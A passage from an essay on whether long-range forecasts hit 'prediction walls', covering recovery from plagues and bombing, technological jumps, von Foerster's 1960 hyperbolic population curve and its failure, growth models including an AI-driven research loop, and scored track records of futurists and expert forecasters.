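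Cities give a cleaner test, because the Black Death's death rate varied almost at random between them. It was about 80 per cent in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona. VoxEU's *How Black Death changed Europe's cities* summarises results for 165 cities, which held 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population. The researchers found hardly any feature of a city, including its size and trade, that predicted how many would die. For every ten percentage points of extra mortality, a city's population had fallen by a further 8.7 points by 1400, so very little had recovered in 50 years, but on average the effect had disappeared by 1500.

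Bombed Japanese cities recovered in under 20 years, while medieval cities took up to 150 years to recover from the plague. Travel was harder in the Middle Ages and serfs were not free to move, but the bigger difference is probably that the plague left nearly everywhere short of people at once. Japan had lost only a few per cent of its people and most of its cities were intact, so people could move to the bombed cities from elsewhere.

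The relative sizes of cities also changed a good deal, which the average doesn't show. Winchester had 5,000 to 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and never regained its former importance, while Hamburg grew rapidly. Cities on coasts, rivers or the crossings of Roman roads did better than others with the same death rate. A forecaster in 1350 might have predicted the total size of Europe's cities in 1500 fairly well and still have been wrong about Winchester.

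Some effects may have been permanent. Jedwab and colleagues connect the plague with the end of serfdom in western Europe, because landlords competing for scarce workers found it hard to keep them tied to the land. This weakens the argument that the Black Death wasn't a historical singularity because it changed nothing irreversibly. But serfdom survived in eastern Europe, and in places became harsher, so scarce labour alone can't have been enough to end it. The fall in inequality was temporary. The richest tenth of Europeans owned 65 to 70 per cent of all wealth before the plague and about half by 1450, but inequality rose again in the sixteenth century.

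### Jumps in technology

Inventions mostly push a series up, unlike bombs and plagues, which push it down. The best collection of cases involving inventions is a survey by AI Impacts, which examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

| | Number found |
|---|---|
| Jumps worth more than 10 years of earlier progress | 88 |
| Of these, jumps worth more than 100 years | 39 |
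| Jumps of more than 100 years that clearly departed from a well-established trend | 14 |
| Separate events behind those 14 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one of the 14 | 12 of 38 |

So about a third of the trends contain a large, clear jump. That is an upper limit, because AI Impacts chose trends where it expected to find jumps. It started from around ninety suggestions, many from people on Facebook and Quora, who were unlikely to suggest technologies that had improved smoothly. Even in this selected group, large, clear jumps accounted for an average of only 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Several famous inventions produced no jump in the series it checked. American deaths from syphilis, for example, were already falling before penicillin, and the drug did not put the decline ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

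A jump tells us little about what comes next. AI Impacts points to marked changes in the rate of progress near a new invention in four cases:

| Series | Invention | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in western Europe | Printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | The ceramic YBCO, 1987 | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
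| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars, 1960s | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |

Four out of 38 is a rough count, because the survey was designed to find jumps, not changes of rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* argues that the change of rate is often the more basic event and the jump only its first sign. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was much taller than any earlier structure, and within a few generations the Egyptians had built others more than twice as high. Nobody built anything taller than those until Lincoln Cathedral, nearly 4,000 years later.

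Faster rates of growth don't necessarily last. The land speed record reached 600 mph in 1965. If it had kept rising by 164 mph a year, it would have been nearly 6,000 mph in 1997, when a British car set it at 763 mph. A forecaster who had missed the jet car altogether would have come closer to the 1997 record than one who had seen it arrive and extended the new trend. Nuclear yields also rose in a burst and then stopped rising.

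### What fades and what lasts

The obvious distinction is between shocks that destroy things and shocks that add knowledge. If a fire burns down a village's only mill, the village tends to return to its old state, because the villagers still know how to build a mill, the stream still runs, and whoever rebuilds will have plenty of customers. If the villagers learn how to build a better mill, there is no similar pull back to the old state, because they have no reason to forget what they learned.

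Jones points out that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, while one new idea can serve them all without being used up. An idea also usually survives the destruction of any one copy. We should therefore expect losses of capital to fade and gains in knowledge to persist. Losses of people should fall somewhere between, since migrants can replace them quickly in one city but only births can replace them across a continent.

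The transatlantic telegraph shows both a return to the old path and a lasting departure from it. The first cable opened in 1858 and cut the time for a short message from many days to hours, a jump that AI Impacts estimates was equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. The cable failed within weeks, and messages went back entirely to travelling by ship. But the engineers had learned from the failure, and in 1866 they laid a cable that lasted.

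New knowledge tends to permanently change the level of a series, but the American record suggests that it usually doesn't change the growth rate, at least for income per person.

The dividing line has exceptions on both sides. Some destruction continues long after the initial shock. Tens of millions of American bomblets in Laos never exploded, and farmers there still can't safely dig some of their land. A shock can also have lasting effects without destroying anything. Berlin was Germany's main airport hub before the Second World War, but Frankfurt took over while the country was divided. When Germany reunited in 1990, the traffic stayed in Frankfurt because airlines had built their networks around it over the previous forty years.

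Expectations may explain part of the difference. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, studied Hiroshima block by block. The bomb levelled almost everything within two kilometres of the centre and spared much of the outskirts, leaving the old centre as the emptiest part of the city. Within five years it was the busiest again. Measured natural advantages, such as altitude and access to water, did not account for this. In their model, people went back because they expected others to go back, and having shops, jobs and neighbours nearby makes a place worth living in. The same model has a second solution in which the centre stays empty because everybody expects it to.

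They suggest that people usually expect a return to normal after a war, which would explain why studies of bombing find reversion while studies of other shocks often find lasting change. The idea is plausible, but they inferred these expectations from a model and had no direct record of what people believed in 1946. They also estimated the model from data for 1955 to 1975, after the recovery was over. If they are right, reversion depends partly on people's confidence that it will happen, which a forecaster can't see in a chart of past trends.

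### Societies that left no record

Nearly all this evidence comes from places that survived. Suppose 100 societies each suffer a disaster, and 70 recover while 30 collapse and stop keeping records. A historian who collects every complete series will find 70 disasters, all followed by recovery. The Japanese study needed population figures from before the war until the 1960s, so it could not have included a city that had disappeared. No large Japanese city disappeared, so the bias there is small. It is probably much larger for the United States, which economists study because it became rich and stayed rich. Argentina was also among the world's richest countries in 1913, but a forecast that extended its earlier growth would have been far too high.

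The data also do not show how a city recovers when most other cities have been destroyed too. Hiroshima recovered after the war with help from the United States, in a country that still had railways, farms and a government. The nearest case to a larger shock is Mexico after the Spanish conquest, where war and new diseases killed most of the people within a century. The population took perhaps three or four hundred years to return to its earlier size, and by then most Mexicans spoke Spanish.

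## Does accelerating growth point to a date past which forecasts fail?

Until the 1960s, world population tended to grow faster the larger it became, despite plagues and wars. Such a curve can reach infinity on a definite date, which looks like a prediction wall. In the *Science* article *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that date for the human population as Friday, 13 November 2026. The date has now passed, and the population is still finite, at about 8.3 billion.

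Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population on the curve doubles each time half the remaining time passes. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

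| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.56 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

The exact day was probably a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The forecast also held only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted people to prevent that growth by halving the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family. Otherwise, they warned, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death." On the paper's curve, there would be one person for every square metre of land only about 11 hours before the population became infinite.

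### Right numbers, wrong direction

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn expected events to prove it unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But the curve stayed within about 12 per cent of the true figure for 40 years, and textbooks quoted it into the 1980s.

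Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that the hyperbolic growth curve was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The curve was less accurate over longer periods. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was much closer to the actual population than the curve's 6.9 billion.

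Accounts differ slightly on when population fell below the curve. MacEachern says it began to do so around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The two lines cross at about that time, so the difference matters little. But the curve had already failed in a more important way, which the crossing date does not show.

On the curve, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.55 per cent for 1963. The actual rate that year was about 2.3 per cent, the highest on record, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Population therefore rose above the curve. The actual rate then began to fall while the curve's kept rising. The two rates met in the mid-1970s, but population stayed above the curve for another 20 years because of its earlier, faster growth. For most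 of the period in which people admired the curve's accuracy, the growth rate was falling when the curve predicted it would rise.

The doubling time of world population has stopped shrinking. Population reached 1 billion around 1800, 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Those doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years. If growth had kept accelerating as the 1960 forecast assumed, the third would have been far shorter than the second. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that the forecast described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

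### Why births fell

The earlier acceleration came mostly from fewer deaths, especially among children. If every woman has six children and half of them die young, three survive to replace two parents, so each generation is about one and a half times the size of the last. If medicine then saves nearly all the children, each generation is about three times the size of the last, and growth is much faster. Growth can't speed up this way again because hardly any child deaths remain to prevent. Further acceleration would require women to have more and more children.

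Women had fewer children instead, from about five each in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Parents who expect their children to survive have less reason to have extra ones. Women gained education, paid work and contraception, and families moved from farms, where children could help with the work, to cities, where they mainly cost money. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, adds that people almost everywhere say in surveys that they want about two children, a built-in limit on growth that he thinks von Foerster overlooked.

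Biological limits would have kept population growth below the curve in any case. Critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. On the curve, the population doubles faster than that from the spring of 2025, when it passes 120 billion people, and actual limits on fertility would have slowed growth much earlier. People in 1960 could therefore see that the formula would fail before 2026, even without knowing about the contraceptive pill. It was much harder to foresee that it would fail within three years, and through people's choices rather than famine.

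### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected human population growth to speed up as the population got larger because people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger group may therefore be better at overcoming hazards and producing what it needs. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model with two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, and that everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. The second comes from Malthus: better technology raises the number of people the land can feed, and population soon grows to that number. In the simplest version, p is population, A is the level of technology, and a dash marks a rate of change:

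1. A′/A = g·p, because each person adds equally to the growth of technology.
2. p is proportional to A, because population rises to whatever technology allows.
3. So p grows at the same percentage rate as A, which gives p′/p = g·p, or p′ = g·p².

This growth reaches infinity in a finite time because 1/p falls steadily to zero. The rate of change of 1/p is −p′/p², which equals −g, so it falls by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, p is infinite. This happens 1/(g·p) years from now, which is 1 divided by the current growth rate. If p is now growing at 1 per cent a year, it reaches infinity in 100 years, and at 2 per cent it does so in 50.

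The same rule shows how far the real world has departed from the model. Growth was 2.3 per cent in 1963, which implied that the model would reach infinity in about 2006. At today's rate of roughly 0.84 per cent, it would do so in about 2145. The projected date has moved 139 years later in 63 years.

If a population p grows according to p′ = g·p^(1+ε), it reaches infinity in a finite time for any ε above zero, not just for ε = 1, where p is squared. At ε = 0, growth is exponential and the population never reaches infinity. Whether the model predicts a doomsday can therefore depend on a small exponent estimated from poor data.

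Kremer found that over most of history, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He also used a natural experiment that began about 12,000 years ago, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. His model implies that places with more people should have had more ideas. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the model, but five places are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame.

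The loop works only if both of Kremer's assumptions hold. There are more people than ever to have ideas, but the second assumption has failed because extra income no longer leads to extra children. Without that assumption, the loop gives no reason to expect a blow-up.

### How firm was the date?

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That would be strong evidence of a stable law. We can roughly check the claim by drawing a hyperbola through two population figures at a time and seeing when it reaches infinity. The figures below up to 1950 are Kremer's, as DeLong reports them in a paper on Equitable Growth's website.

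| Two population figures | Year of infinity |
|---|---|
| 4 million in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC | About 220 BC |
| 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 | About 420 |
| 170 million in AD 1, 265 million in 1000 | About 2790 |
| 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 | About 2330 |
| 425 million in 1500, 720 million in 1750 | About 2110 |
| 720 million in 1750, 1.2 billion in 1850 | About 2000 |
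| 1.2 billion in 1850, 2.5 billion in 1950 | About 2040 |
| 2.5 billion in 1950, 8.3 billion in 2026 | About 2060 |

If one hyperbola described the whole of history, every row would give the same year. The early rows give very different years, and only those since 1750 fall within a few decades of 2026. The last row gives 2060 even though growth has been slowing for six decades. Any two points on a rising series produce a blow-up date, so getting one is not evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

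In more careful fits, the hyperbola describes only a limited period. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, following a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Ediev thinks the 1960 curve fits extremely well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. So the pattern that von Foerster and his colleagues traced over two millennia may have lasted only about 300 years.

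Even within that period, the date is uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit reasonably well. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, written after 30 years of slowing growth, finds faster-than-exponential growth in both population and world output and puts the critical date around 2052.

### Guesses about the distant past

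Arguments about whole economies use a longer and weaker record. There are no direct counts of the world's population or output in 10,000 BC, for example. Hanson (2000) describes DeLong's series of world output, which goes back a million years. For a long period without direct estimates, DeLong assumed that population growth and income per person had the same linear relation as they did from about 1850 to 1950. Because he inferred income in that period from population, his figures can't independently confirm a theory that links the two.

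The oldest population figures come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who cited no sources for them and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Hanson replaced some of them with newer ones. Kremer relied on Deevey for the period before 10,000 BC and on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for much of the later period. DeLong warned that such numbers aren't necessarily correct just because authorities agree on them, since the authorities may have copied one another.

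*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel, focuses on these weaknesses. Garfinkel argued that most estimates from before about 1500 are close to guesswork, and that the case for steadily accelerating growth depends heavily on them. He saw no good evidence that growth rates rose along with population between the spread of farming and the early modern period. The table above is consistent with this, since population took a thousand years after AD 1 to grow by about half. If Garfinkel is right, growth was slow for a long period and then sped up sharply, and a smooth curve drawn through both periods will make it look as if growth followed a single law throughout.

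*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) argues the opposite. It plots the reciprocal of output, which falls in a straight line under hyperbolic growth, and concludes that economies never took off from stagnation. A hyperbola stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, so people mistake its two ends for different regimes. This warning about misleading graphs is fair, but the reciprocal of a very small and uncertain number is very large and uncertain, so the early points are little help in judging whether the line is straight.

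### A few steady modes, or one unstable process

Hanson treated the same history as a sequence of exponential modes. In his model, world output doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, about every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode, which the world as a whole has not fully reached. Each mode starts as a negligible part of the economy and eventually outgrows the previous one. Growth within each mode has a constant rate, so output never becomes infinite in this model.

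Both transitions multiplied the growth rate by 100 to 250. If a third did the same, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson said the record is only weak evidence that such a change will come within a century. He was right to be cautious, since he had only two transitions to generalise from.

A new growth mode could also arrive with little warning. Suppose it accounts for a thousandth of the economy and doubles every two weeks. It would equal the rest of the economy after ten doublings, or 20 weeks. Total output would look normal until the last two months or so, though anyone who knew about the new sector could have calculated the date in advance.

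David Roodman, an economist then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a third approach in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, shocks accumulate, so unexpectedly high output in one century raises both the starting point and the growth rate for the next. Earlier fits treated each departure from the curve as an isolated error. Roodman fitted the model to 12,000 years of world output and simulated many futures. In half of them, output reached infinity by 2047.

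Growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades was slower. This pattern is easier to reconcile with separate growth modes than with a single process. Roodman didn't think infinite output was possible. He took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods, and showed that adding natural resources to the model could produce a collapse as well as an explosion.

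### Ceilings are hard to forecast too

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks all such explosions are the early parts of S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he points out that a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential one until it reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling. By then the exponential is 15 per cent above the logistic curve, which has yet to grow about sevenfold.

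Modis had one notable success. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 per cent of American deaths in the 1990s, when others expected far worse, and it did level off at around that share. His other ceilings have done badly:

- He expected internet use in the United States to stop at 72 per cent of the population. More than nine Americans in ten now use it.
- He thought that the number of transistors on a chip could rise at most eightfold from its level in 2012, when the processor at the end of his series had about 3 billion. Apple was selling one with 57 billion by 2021.
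- He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. It has averaged a little over 2 per cent a year since then, with no steady decline.

Modis's projection of world population depends on how far back his data go. An S-curve fitted to data since 1900 flattens during this century, while one fitted to data since the time of Christ rises to 1.75 trillion people by 2700. He gives that figure an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, but even the low end is about 50 times today's population.

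A logistic curve levels off instead of reaching infinity, which is surely right in general, because no physical quantity grows forever. But predicting where growth will level off is as much an extrapolation as predicting the date when a curve would reach infinity, and early data contain almost no information about either.

### Choosing the milestones

Some writers trace the acceleration back to the Big Bang by counting major events instead of people or dollars. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones such as the first cells, stone tools, writing and the computer, and showed the gaps between them shrinking. He borrowed one of his lists from Modis.

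Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted this list with a very simple equation:

y = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives about one per century around 1829 and about one per thousand years around AD 29. Its R² is 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A separate list of milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave a date of 2027. Korotayev was struck by how close both dates are to von Foerster's, and concluded that a real regularity governs the growth of complexity over billions of years.

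A simpler explanation is that scholars list more events from recent history because it is more familiar and seems to need finer divisions. A scholar in 1500 might list great events from 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years earlier. Each event is followed by a gap of half its age, so the rate of events, 1 divided by the gap, is exactly 2 divided by the age. This is a perfect hyperbola with nearly the same constant as Korotayev's. It reaches infinity in 1500, and a scholar with the same habits in any other century would also find the singularity in his own time.

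Modis and Panov worked independently, but both compiled their lists in the early 2000s, so shared habits would lead them to similar dates. The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because the milestones span about nine powers of ten and R² in a logarithmic regression measures errors relative to that range. Even if the points were typically off by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.99.

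Modis acknowledged weaknesses in his data. One of his 15 sources came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one set came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also said the acceleration might be an illusion, since people remember recent events better. For example, an acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook. His worry resembles Chislenko's remark that every generation watches whatever is about to peak.

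The same list of milestones is consistent with several different futures. When Modis fitted an exponential curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022 and change would become infinite within another year. When he fitted a logistic curve, the next milestones were due in 2033 and 2078. Kurzweil expects an explosion in the 2040s, while Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflexion point after which change slows. Population counts avoid one weakness of such lists, because nobody has to judge which events are important enough to include.

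### What a blow-up date can tell us

Kurzweil and Korotayev can draw opposite conclusions from the same curve because a hyperbolic formula does not describe what happens after its singularity. The model fails at that date, but this does not mean that forecasting in general does.

If the fit is good, the relationship behind it must break before the blow-up date, since nothing real becomes infinite. In 1960 it was valuable to know that something about human reproduction had to change within a lifetime. The curve could not show whether the cause would be famine, war or birth control, but a forecaster could study birth rates and find out. By the 1980s, demographers could see that growth was slowing, and 2026 was becoming easier to forecast as it came closer. Population growth had a structural break in the 1960s, but there was no prediction wall at the equation's blow-up date.

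### Could machines restart the loop?

The population loop broke because new ideas stopped leading to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that artificial intelligence might restore it by turning money into researchers. Better technology would make the world richer, the money would buy more machines that do research, and those machines would improve technology further, without the need for a growing population.

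Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let R be the number of machine researchers, and suppose that

A′/A = g·R ÷ A^β,

where β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as technology advances. If the money for machines rises in step with technology, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). For β below 1, growth accelerates and reaches infinity in finite time, on paper. At β = 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it slows down.

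In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. On those figures, a feedback loop confined to chips could keep accelerating, but one that had to improve the whole economy would slow down. The threshold is easier to reach if machines also build more machines, because R can then grow faster than A. It is harder to reach if research has to wait for experiments, as More argued. AI already speeds up AI research, but that is a single field where conditions for such a loop are favourable.

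The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His central question was whether people can substitute computing for other goods and for workers. Suppose that computing becomes 30 per cent more productive each year and everything else 1 per cent. If computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy, overall growth is about 2.5 per cent. If people can make the substitution, computing's share rises, and growth exceeds 15 per cent once that share reaches half. If they can't, falling prices shrink computing's share, and growth falls towards 1 per cent.

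Nordhaus tested for several signs of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the recent progress in AI, but anyone can repeat the tests with new figures to see whether the answer has changed.

World output so far shows no sign of hyperbolic growth. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fits World Bank data with a growth rate that settles at about 2.5 per cent a year, which is exponential growth that doubles output every 27 years. If the feedback loop restarted, the first sign would be a growth rate that kept rising for several years. Birchenall, whose essay examines the previous hyperbolic curve, cautions that rapid progress in AI may be real and important without leading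 to endless acceleration.

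## How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

If prediction walls exist, forecasters' track records should show a sudden drop in accuracy instead of the smooth decline that Hanson's fog implies.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance therefore scores

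(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens, or

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Lower is better. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything always scores 0.25.

### What a wall would look like

In fog, a ten-year forecast should be about equally good whenever somebody makes it. With a wall, the date matters more than the horizon, because every forecast that crosses the wall fails. These invented Brier scores show the difference for a wall in 1945:

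| Made in | About | Years ahead | Score in fog | Score with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1944 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1944 | 1947 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1930 | 1940 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1940 | 1950 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1950 | 1960 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The second row is the most telling, because a wall would ruin even a three-year forecast.

A wall may not show up on a chart of average error against horizon. Suppose somebody makes a three-year and a twenty-year forecast every year for 40 years, and there is a wall halfway through. Only three of the three-year forecasts cross it, but twenty of the twenty-year forecasts do. The average error therefore rises gradually with the horizon, just as it would if there were no wall and the future simply became harder to predict with distance. To distinguish the two cases, we have to compare forecasts that cross the date of the wall with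 forecasts of the same horizon that don't.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent were accurate by this measure. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

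About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much better record than in the other fields. Albright advised forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs allow more people to experiment. Von Neumann's best forecasts in 1955 were also about computers.

It is hard to say whether 45 per cent is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. But Kahn and Wiener were clearly too confident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Elsewhere they denied trying to predict the future, but Muehlhauser points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave some of them odds as high as five to one in favour, so they must have thought the first hundred were more than 83 per cent likely.

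If Kahn and Wiener had given all 100 items a 90 per cent chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50 per cent chance. They knew a good deal about what people might invent, but their stated confidence would have badly misled a planner.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the research organisation RAND tried to improve forecasts by pooling expert opinions. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), they sent several rounds of questionnaires to about 80 experts in six fields, from automation to the prevention of war. After each round, the experts saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. This procedure, called the *Delphi method*, gave a median date for each event and a range covering the middle half of the answers. The range measures how much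 the experts disagreed, not how likely they were to be right, so experts who all make the same mistake will produce a narrow range.

The hit rate for this study depends heavily on how the scorer interprets its forecasts. One forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988 is no easier to score. Some of the clearer forecasts failed, including a crewed landing on Mars before 2000.

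### Why scorers disagree about futurists

The research consultancy Arb scored the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its published spreadsheet lists each prediction's date, target year, difficulty and whether it was strictly correct. Of the predictions Arb could clearly mark right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and Heinlein did worse. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

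The programmer Dan Luu gave a much harsher assessment in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He worked through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that 10 per cent of Patrick Dixon's predictions were accurate, 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's and 3 per cent of Michio Kaku's. Several others had been too vague to score or had mostly written about dates still to come. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent right, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

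Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86 per cent of his predictions came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, citing a list on Wikipedia, counted 115 out of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked an archived copy of that list and arrived at 7 per cent, so the gap must come almost entirely from how the predictions were scored.

Differences in scoring can easily produce gaps this large. Suppose a prediction has five parts, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of coming true. On average, a scorer who gives credit for each part will report 60 per cent, but one who requires all five will report about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). Vague predictions have a similar effect. If 30 of 100 predictions are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are unclear, the hit rate is 30, 50 or 70 per cent, depending on whether the scorer counts the unclear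 ones as wrong, leaves them out or counts them as right.

The samples also differ, since many of Luu's futurists became famous for applying one big idea to everything, which he thinks is one cause of bad predictions. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that the gain would exceed one year per year within a decade. The true figure for the United States was about 0.2 years per year. The trend did not break, and the forecast failed because it started from the wrong number and assumed acceleration. Since forecasts can fail for such reasons, a low hit rate is not evidence of a prediction wall.

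### Nuclear states and national borders

Unlike these scorers, Tetlock had forecasters state probabilities in advance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores answers that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely particular borders were to change or regions to break away. Forecasters had about a minute per country.

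The table gives average Brier scores. "Base rate" is the score from assigning every item on the list the same probability of change, equal to the share of items that later changed. This is a demanding standard, since nobody could have known that share beforehand.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
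| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All these scores look excellent compared with 0.25, mostly because change was rare. A forecaster who said no country would ever acquire nuclear weapons would have scored 0.12 over 25 years.

A better test of skill pairs a forecast about a country that changed with a forecast about one that didn't, and counts how often the first gave a higher probability of change. Guessing would be right half the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a later commentary, reported that nuclear specialists were right 98 per cent of the time at 5 years and 97 per cent at 25. The other forecasters' accuracy fell from 93 to 89 per cent. On borders, accuracy fell from about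 86 to 75 per cent, and being a specialist didn't help.

They think the difference comes from how regular the causes are. A country needs certain materials and engineers to build a bomb, and its leaders need a reason to want one. A specialist can check for each of these. Borders change for many more reasons, and someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about a war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

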